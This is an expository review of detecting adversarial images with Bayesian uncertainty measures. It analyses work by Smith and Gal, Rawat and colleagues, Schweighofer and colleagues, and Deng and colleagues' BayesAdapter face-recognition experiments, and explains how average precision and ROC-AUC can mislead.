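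These errors occur in widely used software. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) examined ten tools, which they estimate more than 3,000 published studies have used. One tool broke ties by input order, and several drew straight lines across ties. The ten tools returned six different areas, from 0.416 to 0.684, for the same blood-cell classifier, which produced many ties because it gave only yes-or-no answers. The step method generally gave the lowest values and straight lines the highest. In a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, the same team ranked first of thirteen under some calculations and last under others.

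The error can go in either direction. The ten-image ranking has no ties, and joining its points with straight lines gives 0.678, slightly below the AP of 0.722. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, offers both calculations, so an "area under the precision-recall curve" reported from scikit-learn could mean either number. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to name the tool, its version and the method, and to avoid straight-line interpolation across ties. For an uncertainty detector, it would also help to state how many images share a score.

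### From a test set to a working system

ROC-AUC measures how often an adversarial image from the test set is more uncertain than a clean one. AP is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, averaged over the thresholds at which each adversarial image is first flagged, and it depends on the test set's mix of adversarial and clean images. Neither score depends on the threshold that a working system would use.

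The AP at one prevalence is not enough to calculate the AP at another. Two hypothetical detectors illustrate this. Detector A scores 90% of the adversarial images above every clean image and orders everything else at random. Detector B puts all the adversarial images and 3.25% of the clean images in a top group, ordered at random. In large test sets they would score as follows.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
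|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| AP when half the images are adversarial | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AP when 1 in 1,000 is adversarial | 0.90 | 0.03 |

On the balanced test set, A and B have essentially the same AP, and B has the higher ROC-AUC. When only one image in 1,000 is adversarial, A is still an excellent detector, but about 97% of B's alarms are false. This difference doesn't show in the balanced AP because B's false alarms come from only 3.25% of the clean images, a small number compared with the adversarial images in that set. At one attack per 1,000 images, they outnumber the attacks more than thirty to one.

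Experimenters often choose the share of adversarial images for convenience, for instance by attacking each clean photograph once, which makes it one half. The share at a real gate is usually unknown and can change as soon as someone decides to attack. A hit rate at a stated false-alarm rate is therefore more useful to a designer than average precision or ROC-AUC, because the designer can use the prevalence formula to calculate precision from the two rates at any prevalence. This assumes that the photographs and attacks at the gate resemble those in the test.

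If attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate must be measured very precisely. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean photographs. At the 95% confidence limit, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and with one attack per 1,000 inputs, its precision would then be about 25%. Establishing a precision of at least 90% at that prevalence would take around 30,000 clean photographs with no false alarms.

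## Whether adversarial images should look uncertain: theory and tests on ordinary images

Photographs are a tiny fraction of the images a grid of pixels could show, since most arrangements of pixels look like static. Researchers call the thin region that photographs occupy the image manifold. Detecting attacks by uncertainty relies on the idea that adversarial images lie slightly off this manifold. An attacker changes each pixel in the direction given by the gradient, whether or not a camera could have produced the result, so there is little reason to expect the altered image to stay among natural photographs. It would then lie where training no longer constrains the network and where plausible weight settings can give different predictions.

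Smith and Gal use this disagreement as a proxy for distance from the manifold, because direct measures work badly. Pixel distance is a poor guide to how similar two images look, and models that estimate the probability of a whole image are hard to scale up.

They checked which score tracks distance from the manifold by blending handwritten digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels of two digits gives an overlay that nobody would write. Averaging their codes in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it, gives a plausible digit that could be read either way. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend. Mutual information rose sharply for the overlays but stayed roughly constant for the plausible digits, and blends of 3,000 random pairs showed the same separation. A detector needs a score that behaves as mutual information did here, although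 overlaying two digits changes an image much more, and more visibly, than an attack does.

### When an ideal network has no adversarial examples

The same two researchers turned the argument into a theorem. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, consider a network that gives the probability $p$ of one of two classes, and call a prediction confident if $p$ is below $\epsilon$ or above $1-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon=0.1$ as a reasonable choice. (This $\epsilon$ is a probability and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) An adversarial example is then either a confidently classified image far from all training data, or a small change to a confidently classified image that produces a confident prediction of the other class. The theorem has two conditions:

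- The network's architecture ignores every transformation that leaves the label unchanged, such as a small shift, and the network classifies all training images and their transformed copies correctly with complete certainty.
- Outside small balls around those images, the mutual information is higher than $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a prediction of $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ this is 0.325.

The balls come from continuity. The network is certain and correct at each training image, and its output cannot jump, so there is some distance within which it remains confident and correct. Any image inside a ball therefore gets the right class. For an image outside all the balls,

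$$H(p)\ \ge\ I\ >\ H(\epsilon),$$

because mutual information never exceeds entropy. An entropy above $H(\epsilon)$ means that $p$ lies between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, so the prediction is not confident. No image in either place meets the definition of an adversarial example.

This proof depends mainly on the second condition, which requires uncertainty to be high wherever the network could otherwise be confidently wrong. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved any such network exists, and that in some architectures uncertainty rises too slowly or not at all.

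The first condition rules out a network that rejects everything except its exact training images, which would have no adversarial examples but would be useless. Gal and Smith also use the condition to answer an objection from Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in many dimensions. Even after 50 million training points, Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples exactly on the spheres, so such examples do not have to lie outside the data distribution. Gal and Smith reply that a network built to be invariant to rotation would need only one training point per sphere to classify every point on both. They concede that it is very difficult to say which transformations a network for photographs should be invariant to.

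They tested the idea with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that many researchers consider the gold standard for Bayesian networks. They generated images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 from a model whose probabilities they knew, so they could calculate how typical each image was. Images became less typical as an attack proceeded. Mutual information under HMC was strongly correlated with how atypical an image was. They then ran the momentum iterative method, an attack that takes many steps and accumulates gradients from earlier ones, against an HMC network and an ordinary network.

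| Largest change per pixel | Network | Attack changes the label | Random noise changes the label | Average entropy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

At the larger budget, the ordinary network's predictions were almost always wrong and showed almost no uncertainty. The attack on the HMC network was only slightly more effective than random noise, and the network's predictions remained uncertain. This is good evidence that a nearly exact posterior behaves as the theory requires, at least on small images of three digits. However, the HMC network was much more sensitive to plain noise, and HMC is too slow for a large network.

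### Gaps in the approximations

The methods that do scale fit the posterior less well. Smith and Gal mapped the uncertainty of a dropout network by decoding each point of a two-dimensional code into an image and computing its mutual information. The map looked sensible close to the training digits, but farther away it had "holes" where the network was confident about nonsense images. In one case, it confidently classified such an image as a 2. Gal and Smith found that HMC gave some uncertainty at many of these points where dropout gave none.

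They attribute the holes to the way dropout approximates the posterior. The fitting criterion heavily penalises including weight settings that are unlikely under the true posterior, but penalises leaving out likely ones much less. As a result, the approximation tends to settle around one mode and underestimate the posterior's spread.

An attacker can search for the holes without using gradients. Gal and Smith picked the confident points farthest from the training data and decoded them into images. The network gave 76% of these nonsense images a class probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for a one-step gradient attack. Both figures come from a sample of only 15 images.

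Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points filled some of the holes in the uncertainty estimates. With four networks instead of one, the momentum attack's success rate on digits fell from 37% to 26% at a budget of 0.1, and from 91% to 79% at 0.175. On photographs of cats and dogs, an ensemble of five raised the ROC-AUC of mutual information substantially, from 0.63 to 0.77. Even at 0.77, a randomly chosen clean photograph would look more uncertain than a randomly chosen attacked one almost a quarter of the time.

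A varied ensemble can also fail if the same altered image fools all its members. Images that fool one network often fool others with a similar architecture, as the black-box attacks on face systems show. The table gives the result for three members and two classes.

| Members fooled | Probability of the wrong class | Average | Ensemble's answer | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.34 | Right | 0.58 |
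| Two | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.66 | Wrong | 0.58 |
| Three, unequally | 0.99, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.83 | Wrong | 0.10 |
| Three, equally | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | Wrong | 0 |

Disagreement is largest when the attack fools only some of the members. It disappears when the attack fools all of them equally, and an attacker who knows the ensemble can aim for that outcome. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, derive the gradient for attacking an averaged prediction. If $p_t$ is the probability of the true class under weight sample $t$, and $J_t$ is that sample's classification loss, the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is

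$$\nabla_x J=\frac{\sum_t p_t\,\nabla_x J_t}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

The more probability a sample gives the true class, the more weight its gradient gets. In the third row of the table, the true class has probabilities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.40, so the three gradients get weights of about 0.02, 0.20 and 0.78. The next step of the attack therefore acts mostly on the sample with the highest probability for the true class, which tends to reduce the disagreement even though the attacker is only trying to cause a wrong answer. A one-step attack has no next step, so it is less likely to make all the samples agree on a wrong answer.

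### Early tests on digits and small photographs

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial images by their dropout variance, the variance of a model's predictions under MC dropout. Smith and Gal attribute the method's success to the close relation between dropout variance and mutual information. Carlini and Wagner surveyed ten detection methods and found that this was the only one that did not fail outright, though attacks designed against it could still evade it.

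Rawat and colleagues compared four kinds of Bayesian network on handwritten digits: MC dropout, two with an independent normal distribution for each weight, and one that models some of the correlations between weights. They attacked each with FGSM, using 100 weight samples to compute both the gradient and the prediction. As the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell quickly, while predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio (the share of weight samples whose predicted class differs from the most common one) all rose. Images made to attack an ordinary network also caused the Bayesian networks to misclassify, and their uncertainty rose on these images too.

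These results support the theory, but Rawat and colleagues give no ROC-AUC, and a higher average does not show how much the scores of clean and attacked images overlap. Their closest comparison of attacked and noisy images used a change of 0.5 per pixel, about eight times the 16/255 budget in the face experiments. At that size, the networks responded to attacks much as they did to random noise. Rawat and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks treat attacked images as lying away from the training data, but a detector could also raise false alarms on grainy photographs for the same reason. One of the four methods was highly confident on some kinds of pure noise, so even distance from the training data did not reliably produce uncertainty.

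In *Scalable Multi-Class Bayesian Support Vector Machines for Structured and Unstructured Data*, Wistuba and Rawat (2018) measured how well uncertainty detects adversarial images. They placed a Bayesian support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate classes by the widest gap, on top of ordinary convolutional layers. They then made one FGSM image from each test image and ranked all the images by variation ratio. On digits, the ROC-AUC was almost 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, detection was poor and became much worse as the attack grew stronger, though it remained better than random.

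Their explanation is that the CIFAR-10 classifier was already unsure about clean photographs, so attacked ones stood out less, and they expected a better classifier to help. This is plausible, but it does not fully explain why stronger attacks were harder to detect, since the clean scores are the same at every attack strength. Another possible cause is that only the final classifier was Bayesian. If an attack moves the convolutional features into the middle of another class, every sample of the final classifier receives features typical of that class, so the samples will agree.

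### Entropy can fall while disagreement rises

Smith and Gal ran a harder test on full-sized photographs of cats and dogs. They retrained only the last layers of a large network, with dropout, and used 20 passes per image. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The clean half of the comparison included photographs with random noise added, so a detector that reacts only to noise would score badly. The attack budgets of 5 and 10 are apparently brightness levels out of 255. The basic iterative method is essentially PGD without the random start.

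| Attack and budget | Entropy, ordinary network | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| One step, 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 |
| Basic iterative, 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Basic iterative, 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| Momentum iterative, 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| Momentum iterative, 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 |

These are ROC-AUC values, so 0.05 means the attacked image had the lower entropy in about 95% of pairs of attacked and clean images. Smith and Gal suggest this happened because many of the clean photographs seemed to be ambiguous for the network, which raised their entropy, and because the attacks made the network more confident than it was on natural images.

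Under the many-step attacks, mutual information still tended to be higher for adversarial images than for unmodified ones, even though predictive entropy fell. The average entropy of the separate predictions must therefore generally have fallen by more than mutual information rose. The predictions from individual weight samples became more confident on average but disagreed with each other slightly more. This is the best early evidence for preferring mutual information, although a score of 0.66 to 0.73 is far too low for a working detector.

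One-step attacks were harder to detect, the opposite of what the argument about unanimous errors would suggest. Only about half of them changed the label. Mutual information scored no better than chance (0.497 and 0.491) even after Smith and Gal removed the failed attacks, which might be expected to look ordinary. Smith and Gal suspected that the poor detection was linked to the low success rate, but left the question open.

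An attack that stops soon after crossing the decision boundary leaves the network uncertain about the image, but a longer attack can leave it more certain than it was about the original. Suppose there are two classes and the network starts by giving the true class a probability of 0.99, for an entropy of 0.056. As the attack lowers that probability to 0.5, entropy rises to its maximum of 0.693. If the attack continues, entropy falls back to 0.056 when the probability reaches 0.01, and to 0.008 when it reaches 0.001.

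### An ensemble under FGSM and PGD

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues saw this difference between attacks in deep ensembles (*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, 2024). They trained ten networks on each of four sets of small images and attacked a single network with a budget of 8/255. They kept only images that this network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, and measured how well various scores separated the original images from the attacked ones.

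Under FGSM, both the attacked network and the ensemble average had higher entropy on attacked images than on clean ones. Entropy-based scores detected the attacked images best, and measures of disagreement such as mutual information did worse. Under PGD, the attacked network's entropy was lower on attacked images than on clean ones, so it detected them worse than random guessing would. The ensemble's entropy was slightly higher on attacked images, and the measures of disagreement detected them best.

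This pattern fits the path described above, since FGSM often stops near the boundary and PGD continues past it. But the attack targeted one network and the detector could use nine others, so the PGD result partly reflects how poorly the images transferred. Schweighofer and colleagues did not attack the whole ensemble, but they expected fairly similar results if they did, because adversarial images tend to transfer between similar networks. The gradient formula is a reason to expect less disagreement among the networks under such an attack.

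They also tested the premise that disagreement indicates distance from the training data, using images that had not been attacked. The detectors had to distinguish the kind of images a network was trained on from a different kind, such as animals and vehicles from house numbers. A measure of disagreement came first in only one of 16 pairings, and entropy-based scores won the rest. The results were similar when they replaced the ensemble with MC dropout or with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one trained setting of the weights. Disagreement did have an advantage in one test of the deep ensembles, on familiar images with moderate blur, noise or other corruption. These images are arguably closer to adversarial images, which also differ only slightly from familiar ones.

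When they scored the PGD test in reverse, treating low uncertainty as the sign of an attack, the attacked network's own entropy became the best detector. They point out that this relies on knowing that the attack had made the network very confident, which a real detector would not know. An attacker who knew about the reversed rule could constrain the attack to keep entropy close to its value on the original image.

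A designer who does not know which attack to expect cannot choose in advance whether to flag high or low entropy. In the cats-and-dogs results, flagging low entropy would raise the dropout network's score from 0.069 to 0.931 against the basic iterative method, but only from 0.480 to 0.520 against the one-step attack. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low values means dividing the permitted false alarms between the two ends. It also works badly for an accurate classifier, whose entropy on many clean images is already near zero, so an overconfident adversarial image cannot fall much below them. And an attack that raises entropy and then lowers it passes back through ordinary values, where the attacker may be able to stop.

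### Learning the direction from hidden features

Training a detector on attacks avoids having to choose the direction by hand. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) pass an image several times through a network, each time drawing its weights from independent normal distributions. They measure how far the values in selected hidden layers lie from those of training images in the predicted class. A simple classifier, trained on clean and adversarial images, combines these distances into one score.

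Its ROC-AUC was 0.941–0.999 across three image sets and three attacks. When the team replaced the Bayesian network with an ordinary one and kept the rest of the method, the ROC-AUC under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.92–0.995, depending on the class, to 0.41–0.73. Random weights therefore seem to make the hidden features much more informative, although the ordinary network had only one pass.

The lowest overall score, 0.941, came from an ImageNet subset under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a very small change that fools the network. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught only 14.6% of those images. On CIFAR-10, PGD showed up mainly in the later layers and Carlini and Wagner's attack in some of the early ones, so the designer needs examples of an attack to know which layers to use. This detector therefore lacks the main advantage of a pure uncertainty score, which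 needs no attacked images to set its threshold.

### Predictions for faces

Feature variance can be high even when the network is confident, so it should avoid one weakness of the class-based scores. Suppose three weight samples predict the same wrong class, with margins of 5, 8 and 11 before the network converts its outputs to probabilities. The probabilities are 0.993, 0.9997 and 0.99998, so mutual information is only about 0.002, even though the largest margin is more than twice the smallest. A score computed directly from the features can still reflect such a difference.

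A close impersonation can force it to be low, however. Let $r$ be the embedding of the victim's photograph, held fixed, and let $U$ be the feature variance of the attacker's final embedding over $T$ weight samples. The average squared distance to the victim then splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert z_t-r\rVert_2^2=\lVert\bar z-r\rVert_2^2+\frac{T-1}{T}\,U(x).$$

In the earlier example, the three samples were at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). If the victim is at (1, 0), the average squared distance is 0.267, of which 0.018 is the squared distance between the average embedding and the victim, and 0.249 is the spread. Neither part can be negative, so an attacker who brings the average squared distance down to 0.2 with 20 weight samples also keeps $U$ below about 0.21. Evasion requires a large distance, which doesn't limit $U$ in this way. The theory therefore predicts that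 impersonation is harder to detect than evasion, at least when the attacker optimises over the weight samples and gets well inside the match threshold. The prediction is weaker for *LiBRe*, which measures variance before the final embedding.

An attacker who computes gradients on a different network, or on a single weight setting, has less control over the spread of the detector's predictions, so those predictions should disagree more. Detection also depends on how much the detector's weights vary, so the partly shared copies in *LiBRe* may work less well than separately trained networks.

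The first condition of Gal and Smith's theorem is especially demanding for open-set recognition because new users do not appear in the training data. The network must be certain about a new user's features but uncertain about a slightly altered photograph of the same person. If it has not learned to handle an unusual pose or lighting, or a group of people with few training photographs, the theory predicts high uncertainty on genuine images, and the false alarms would mostly affect those users.

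## The face-recognition experiment scored by average precision

*BayesAdapter* makes an already trained network Bayesian. Deng and colleagues tested it on faces by measuring how well mutual information ranks attacked photographs above clean ones. Some versions ranked them almost perfectly, and others ranked them almost as badly as possible.

### Turning a trained network into a Bayesian one

Training a Bayesian network from random weights is slow and often gives a less accurate network. Ordinary training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and with this penalty it already finds a peak of the posterior, provided that the prior is a bell curve around zero. *BayesAdapter* starts from that peak. It replaces the single setting with a distribution $q(w\mid\theta)$ and trains for a few more epochs (passes through the training images) to maximise

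$$\mathbb E_{q(w\mid\theta)}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i;w)\Big]-\frac1n D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(w\mid\theta)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The first term rewards weight samples that label the $n$ training images correctly. The second penalises distributions that differ from the prior $p(w)$.

In the simpler version, $q$ is a mean-field Gaussian whose means start at the trained weights. Let $\psi$ be the logarithm of one weight's standard deviation and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay. The second term then pushes $\psi$ by

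$$-\lambda e^{2\psi}+\frac1n,$$

which is zero when the weight's spread equals the prior's. In the face network, the prior's standard deviation was about 0.064, while the weights started with standard deviations between 0.0025 and 0.0067. So the term widens them, but only weakly, because $n$ is nearly half a million. After a few epochs, the final spread probably still depends heavily on the starting one.

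The second version is a parameter-sharing ensemble. Each layer has one shared weight matrix $\bar w$, and copy $c$ multiplies it entry by entry with a small matrix product of its own:

$$w^{(c)}=\big(l^{(c)}r^{(c)}\big)\circ\bar w .$$

Here $l^{(c)}$ is a single column and $r^{(c)}$ a single row. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each copy adds only 2,000 numbers. Deng and colleagues' ImageNet network grew from 25.6 to 27.2 million parameters with 20 copies. The copies can differ in every layer, but only through $l^{(c)}$ and $r^{(c)}$.

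Both versions draw separate weights for every training image. If all the images in a batch share one draw, an unusual draw distorts the whole training step. In a one-layer toy model, sharing one draw made the gradient variance more than 100 times larger.

A Bayesian epoch on ImageNet took about 2.1 times as long as an ordinary one. Ninety ordinary epochs plus 12 Bayesian ones therefore take about as long as 115 ordinary epochs, while 90 Bayesian epochs from scratch take about as long as 189.

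### Demanding uncertainty on noisy and fake images

Without further training, the Bayesian networks were more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Deng and colleagues responded with uncertainty regularisation, which adds a reward for high mutual information on a batch $B_o$ of noisy or fake images:

$$\frac{1}{|B_o|}\sum_{x\in B_o}\min\big(I(x),\gamma\big).$$

The cap $\gamma$ is meant to stop the reward from growing once an image is uncertain enough. It was set to 0.75 because clean images usually scored below that.

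The cap may never have taken effect, because they saved time during training by estimating $I$ from only two weight samples. The mutual information of two samples cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. If they used natural logarithms, every noisy image stayed below the cap, and training kept pushing the two samples towards complete disagreement. At test time they used 20 samples, which allow values up to about 3.0.

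The batch $B_o$ held photographs with uniform random noise and a set of 1,000 fakes. The noisy photographs took little computation to make and stood in for PGD images, none of which were in the batch. For the face network, the fakes came from three face-manipulation programs, DeepFakes, FaceSwap and Face2Face, and the team blurred or compressed some of the fakes for variety. They expected the network to become uncertain about unseen images with "similar fingerprints".

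It is unclear how strong the noise was in the face training. Two versions of the paper report using a quarter of the attack budget, or 4/255, to make the network more sensitive. A 2021 version reports using the full budget, although all three give the same scores for the regularised networks.

Deng and colleagues call the regularisation "biased yet meaningful" and accept that it may pull the network away from the posterior that its prior implies. The network was also trained directly to be uncertain about images with small pixel changes. A high score from a regularised network is therefore weaker evidence for the theory that adversarial images look uncertain because they lie far from the training data.

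### The test on seven sets of faces

The face network was MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, trained for 90 epochs on a collection of photographs called CASIA. The fine-tuning lasted 16 epochs in the first version of the paper and four in the 2021 version. The team tested the result on seven sets of photograph pairs:

- LFW has ordinary photographs from the web.
- CPLFW pairs photographs with different poses, and CALFW pairs photographs taken at different ages.
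- CFP-FF pairs two frontal views, and CFP-FP pairs a frontal view with a profile.
- VGGFace2 also pairs frontal and profile views, and AgeDB-30 has age gaps of 30 years.

The system matched faces by averaging each image's embeddings over several weight samples and comparing the distances between these averages. It measured uncertainty as mutual information, computed from the next layer's probabilities over the training identities. Disagreement among the weight samples about those identities could reveal an unusual image, even when the person was not in the training set.

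Regularisation hardly affected recognition accuracy. The ordinary network's accuracy ranged from 84.0% on CPLFW to 98.2% on LFW, and the regularised Gaussian was within one percentage point of it on every set.

The attack was PGD with 20 steps of 1/255 and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Deng and colleagues scored each method by AP, which they considered "more suitable than the ROC-AUC metric when there is class imbalance". An ordinary network provides no mutual information for ranking images, so they used its predictive entropy instead. They state this substitution in the first version of the paper and repeat the same figures in the later tables.

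| Test set | Ordinary network (entropy) | MC dropout | Gaussian trained from scratch | Fine-tuned Gaussian, first version | Fine-tuned Gaussian, revised | Fine-tuned ensemble | Gaussian with regularisation | Ensemble with regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 0.191 | 0.965 | 0.399 | 0.189 | 0.232 | 0.939 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CPLFW | 0.192 | 0.946 | 0.282 | 0.189 | 0.212 | 0.746 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
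| CALFW | 0.191 | 0.959 | 0.429 | 0.189 | 0.236 | 0.936 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CFP-FF | 0.211 | 0.965 | 0.390 | 0.193 | 0.242 | 0.923 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CFP-FP | 0.205 | 0.949 | 0.271 | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.667 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| VGGFace2 | 0.200 | 0.954 | 0.291 | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.786 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| AgeDB-30 | 0.199 | 0.952 | 0.327 | 0.190 | 0.216 | 0.896 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

These figures come from the preprints. When Deng and colleagues published the method at a conference in 2022, they kept the recognition accuracies for five of the sets but left out the detection tables and the regularisation. They gave no reason, and may have left them out only because the paper had a narrower scope.

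The team also used the networks to detect 10,000 DeepFakes, faces that software had swapped or manipulated. The regularised networks had an average precision of 0.986 or more on every set. MC dropout ranged from 0.664 to 0.874, the plain ensemble from 0.504 to 0.899, and the ordinary network from 0.375 to 0.519. Random scoring would give between 0.42 and 0.50. The plain Gaussian's scores changed most between versions of the paper, from 0.248–0.309 to 0.441–0.788, so they seem to depend heavily on the details of fine-tuning.

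### Recognising the worst possible ranking

The low scores are easiest to interpret on ordinary photographs because the proportions are simpler. If the team attacked each clean photograph once, half of the images in the PGD tests were adversarial. The fake-image test on ImageNet had 1,000 fakes, and the standard validation set has 50,000 clean photographs. The last two rows of the table are based on these proportions.

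| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (entropy) | 0.307 | 0.308 | 0.010 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.308 | 0.311 | 0.015 |
| MC dropout | 0.308 | 0.309 | 0.012 |
| Gaussian trained from scratch | 0.307 | 0.310 | 0.021 |
| Fine-tuned Gaussian | 0.307 | 0.387 | 0.013 |
| Gaussian with regularisation | 0.993 | 0.964 | 0.848 |
| Random ranking | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.020 |
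| Worst possible ranking | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.010 |

On CIFAR-10, every method without regularisation scored within 0.001 of the minimum. Nearly every attacked image therefore had lower uncertainty than nearly every clean one. Deng and colleagues confirm this with histograms of mutual information, and describe the uncertainty on attacked images as systematically lower.

The regularised network detected ImageNet fakes very well, although its average precision of 0.848 looks like its weakest result. Fakes made up only 2% of that test, so a random ranking would have scored 0.020.

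A second ImageNet test shows that comparing AP values across tests can be misleading. Deng and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with FGSM, using gradients from a different network. The ordinary network's AP was 0.011, which is possible only with at least 40,000 clean images, so they probably used all 50,000. The Laplace approximation scored 0.125 and the Gaussian trained from scratch 0.202, about six and ten times the random score. The regularised network scored 0.882. Under PGD, the Laplace approximation and the Gaussian had higher APs, 0.311 and 0.310, but these were close to the worst possible for that test.

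### What share of the faces was adversarial

The same comparison for the face results depends on how many of the photographs were adversarial, which Deng and colleagues do not state. The minimum possible AP rises with the adversarial share and reaches 0.189 when that share is a third, so an AP of 0.189 means that at most about a third of the photographs were adversarial.

The DeepFake results help because the number of fakes is known. The standard LFW, CPLFW, CALFW and AgeDB-30 tests each have 6,000 pairs, or 12,000 photographs counting repeats. Each CFP test has 7,000 pairs, and the VGGFace2 test has 5,000. If the team compared the 10,000 DeepFakes with all the photographs in each set, the minimum AP should vary between sets as follows. The last column gives the plain Gaussian's results from the first version.

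| Test set | Clean photographs | Minimum AP | Reported AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, CPLFW, CALFW | 12,000 | 0.273 | 0.273 on each |
| AgeDB-30 | 12,000 | 0.273 | 0.275 |
| CFP-FF, CFP-FP | 14,000 | 0.245 | 0.251, 0.248 |
| VGGFace2 | 10,000 | 0.307 | 0.309 |

The match is too close to be a coincidence, so the clean photographs were almost certainly all the photographs in the pairs. Half the pairs in these tests show the same person. If the team attacked both photographs in every such pair, LFW had 6,000 adversarial photographs and 12,000 clean ones, so one third of the total were adversarial.

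If only one photograph in each same-person pair were attacked, the share would be one fifth. A random ranking would then score 0.200, and the plain Gaussian's scores of 0.189 to 0.193 would mean it had no useful information. This is less likely, because the scores on all seven sets would have to fall below 0.200 by nearly the same amount. The same network also gave the worst possible ranking for DeepFakes, and for PGD on CIFAR-10.

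The figure of one third is still an inference. The public code does not confirm it, because the guide to the team's software library, *A plug-and-play implementation for Bayesian fine-tuning*, demonstrates the method on CIFAR-10, not faces. On either reading, the ordinary network and the plain Gaussian could not detect the attacked faces by high uncertainty.

Under the more likely reading, the average precision scores of 0.189 on faces, 0.307 on CIFAR-10 and 0.010 on ImageNet fakes all come from a completely reversed ranking. ROC-AUC would have been about 0 in each case.

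### Why more certainty on attacked images

PGD often continues well past the decision boundary, which explains the low entropy. Mutual information can fail in the same way when the weight samples are nearly identical. Suppose there are two classes, the average probability of one is $p$, and the log-odds vary slightly between samples with variance $s^2$. Then

$$I\approx\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,s^2 .$$

At $p=0.9$ this is $0.045s^2$, and at $p=0.999$ it is about $0.0005s^2$, so the image with the more confident prediction would need 90 times the variance to get the same score. With a narrow Gaussian around one trained setting, mutual information therefore behaves much like entropy. On CIFAR-10, the plain Gaussian's mutual information was mostly below about 0.04, which suggests that its samples rarely disagreed much.

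The attack is another reason. Deng and colleagues computed its gradient through the averaged prediction of 20 weight samples, so each step concentrated on the samples the attack had not yet fooled. Schweighofer and colleagues found that disagreement within a deep ensemble did detect PGD images, but their attack targeted only one member. Deng and colleagues also tested a deep ensemble of five separately trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found its uncertainty unreliable. Using more varied networks is therefore not enough when the attacker optimises against all of them.

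### MC dropout on faces

MC dropout's ranking was close to the worst possible on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on faces its average precision was 0.946 to 0.965, without any regularisation. Deng and colleagues call this surprising and suspect that it depends on where they placed the dropout. They put it inside the convolutional blocks of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, but just before the final classification layer of the face network, where it switched off a fifth of the units.

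Only the step from the embedding to the training identities was random, so the embedding was identical in all 20 passes. The success of this setup is surprising, since Wistuba and Rawat's detector was also Bayesian only at the end and did poorly on CIFAR-10.

Open-set recognition may help explain the difference. The people in the clean photographs are not among the classifier's training identities, and it may spread their probability over many of those identities in every pass. Suppose every pass on a clean photograph gives 1% to each of the same 100 identities. The entropy is 4.61, but mutual information is zero because the distribution is the same in every pass. Suppose that half the passes on an attacked photograph give one identity 0.99 and another 0.01, and the other half swap these values. Entropy falls to 0.693, while mutual information rises to 0.637. The attacked photograph would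 then rank below the clean one by entropy but above it by mutual information.

This would also explain why the ordinary network did so badly on the same faces. Part of the gap between it and MC dropout may come from the change of score, from entropy to mutual information, rather than from dropout itself. The dropout network's AP using entropy would help to separate the two effects, but the tables give only its AP using mutual information.

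The placement of dropout cannot be the whole explanation. The plain ensemble, whose copies differ throughout the network, scored up to 0.939 on faces, and the Gaussian trained from scratch scored up to 0.429, compared with a minimum of about 0.189. The face task or the face attack seems to have made detection easier for several methods. A simple test of the team's guess would be to move dropout into the face network's convolutional blocks.

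### Profile views look uncertain too

The plain ensemble did well on frontal faces and much worse on profiles. Its AP against PGD fell from 0.923 on CFP-FF to 0.667 on CFP-FP, although both sets come from the same collection of people. MC dropout's AP fell only from 0.965 to 0.949, and the regularised Gaussian's from 0.999 to 0.983.

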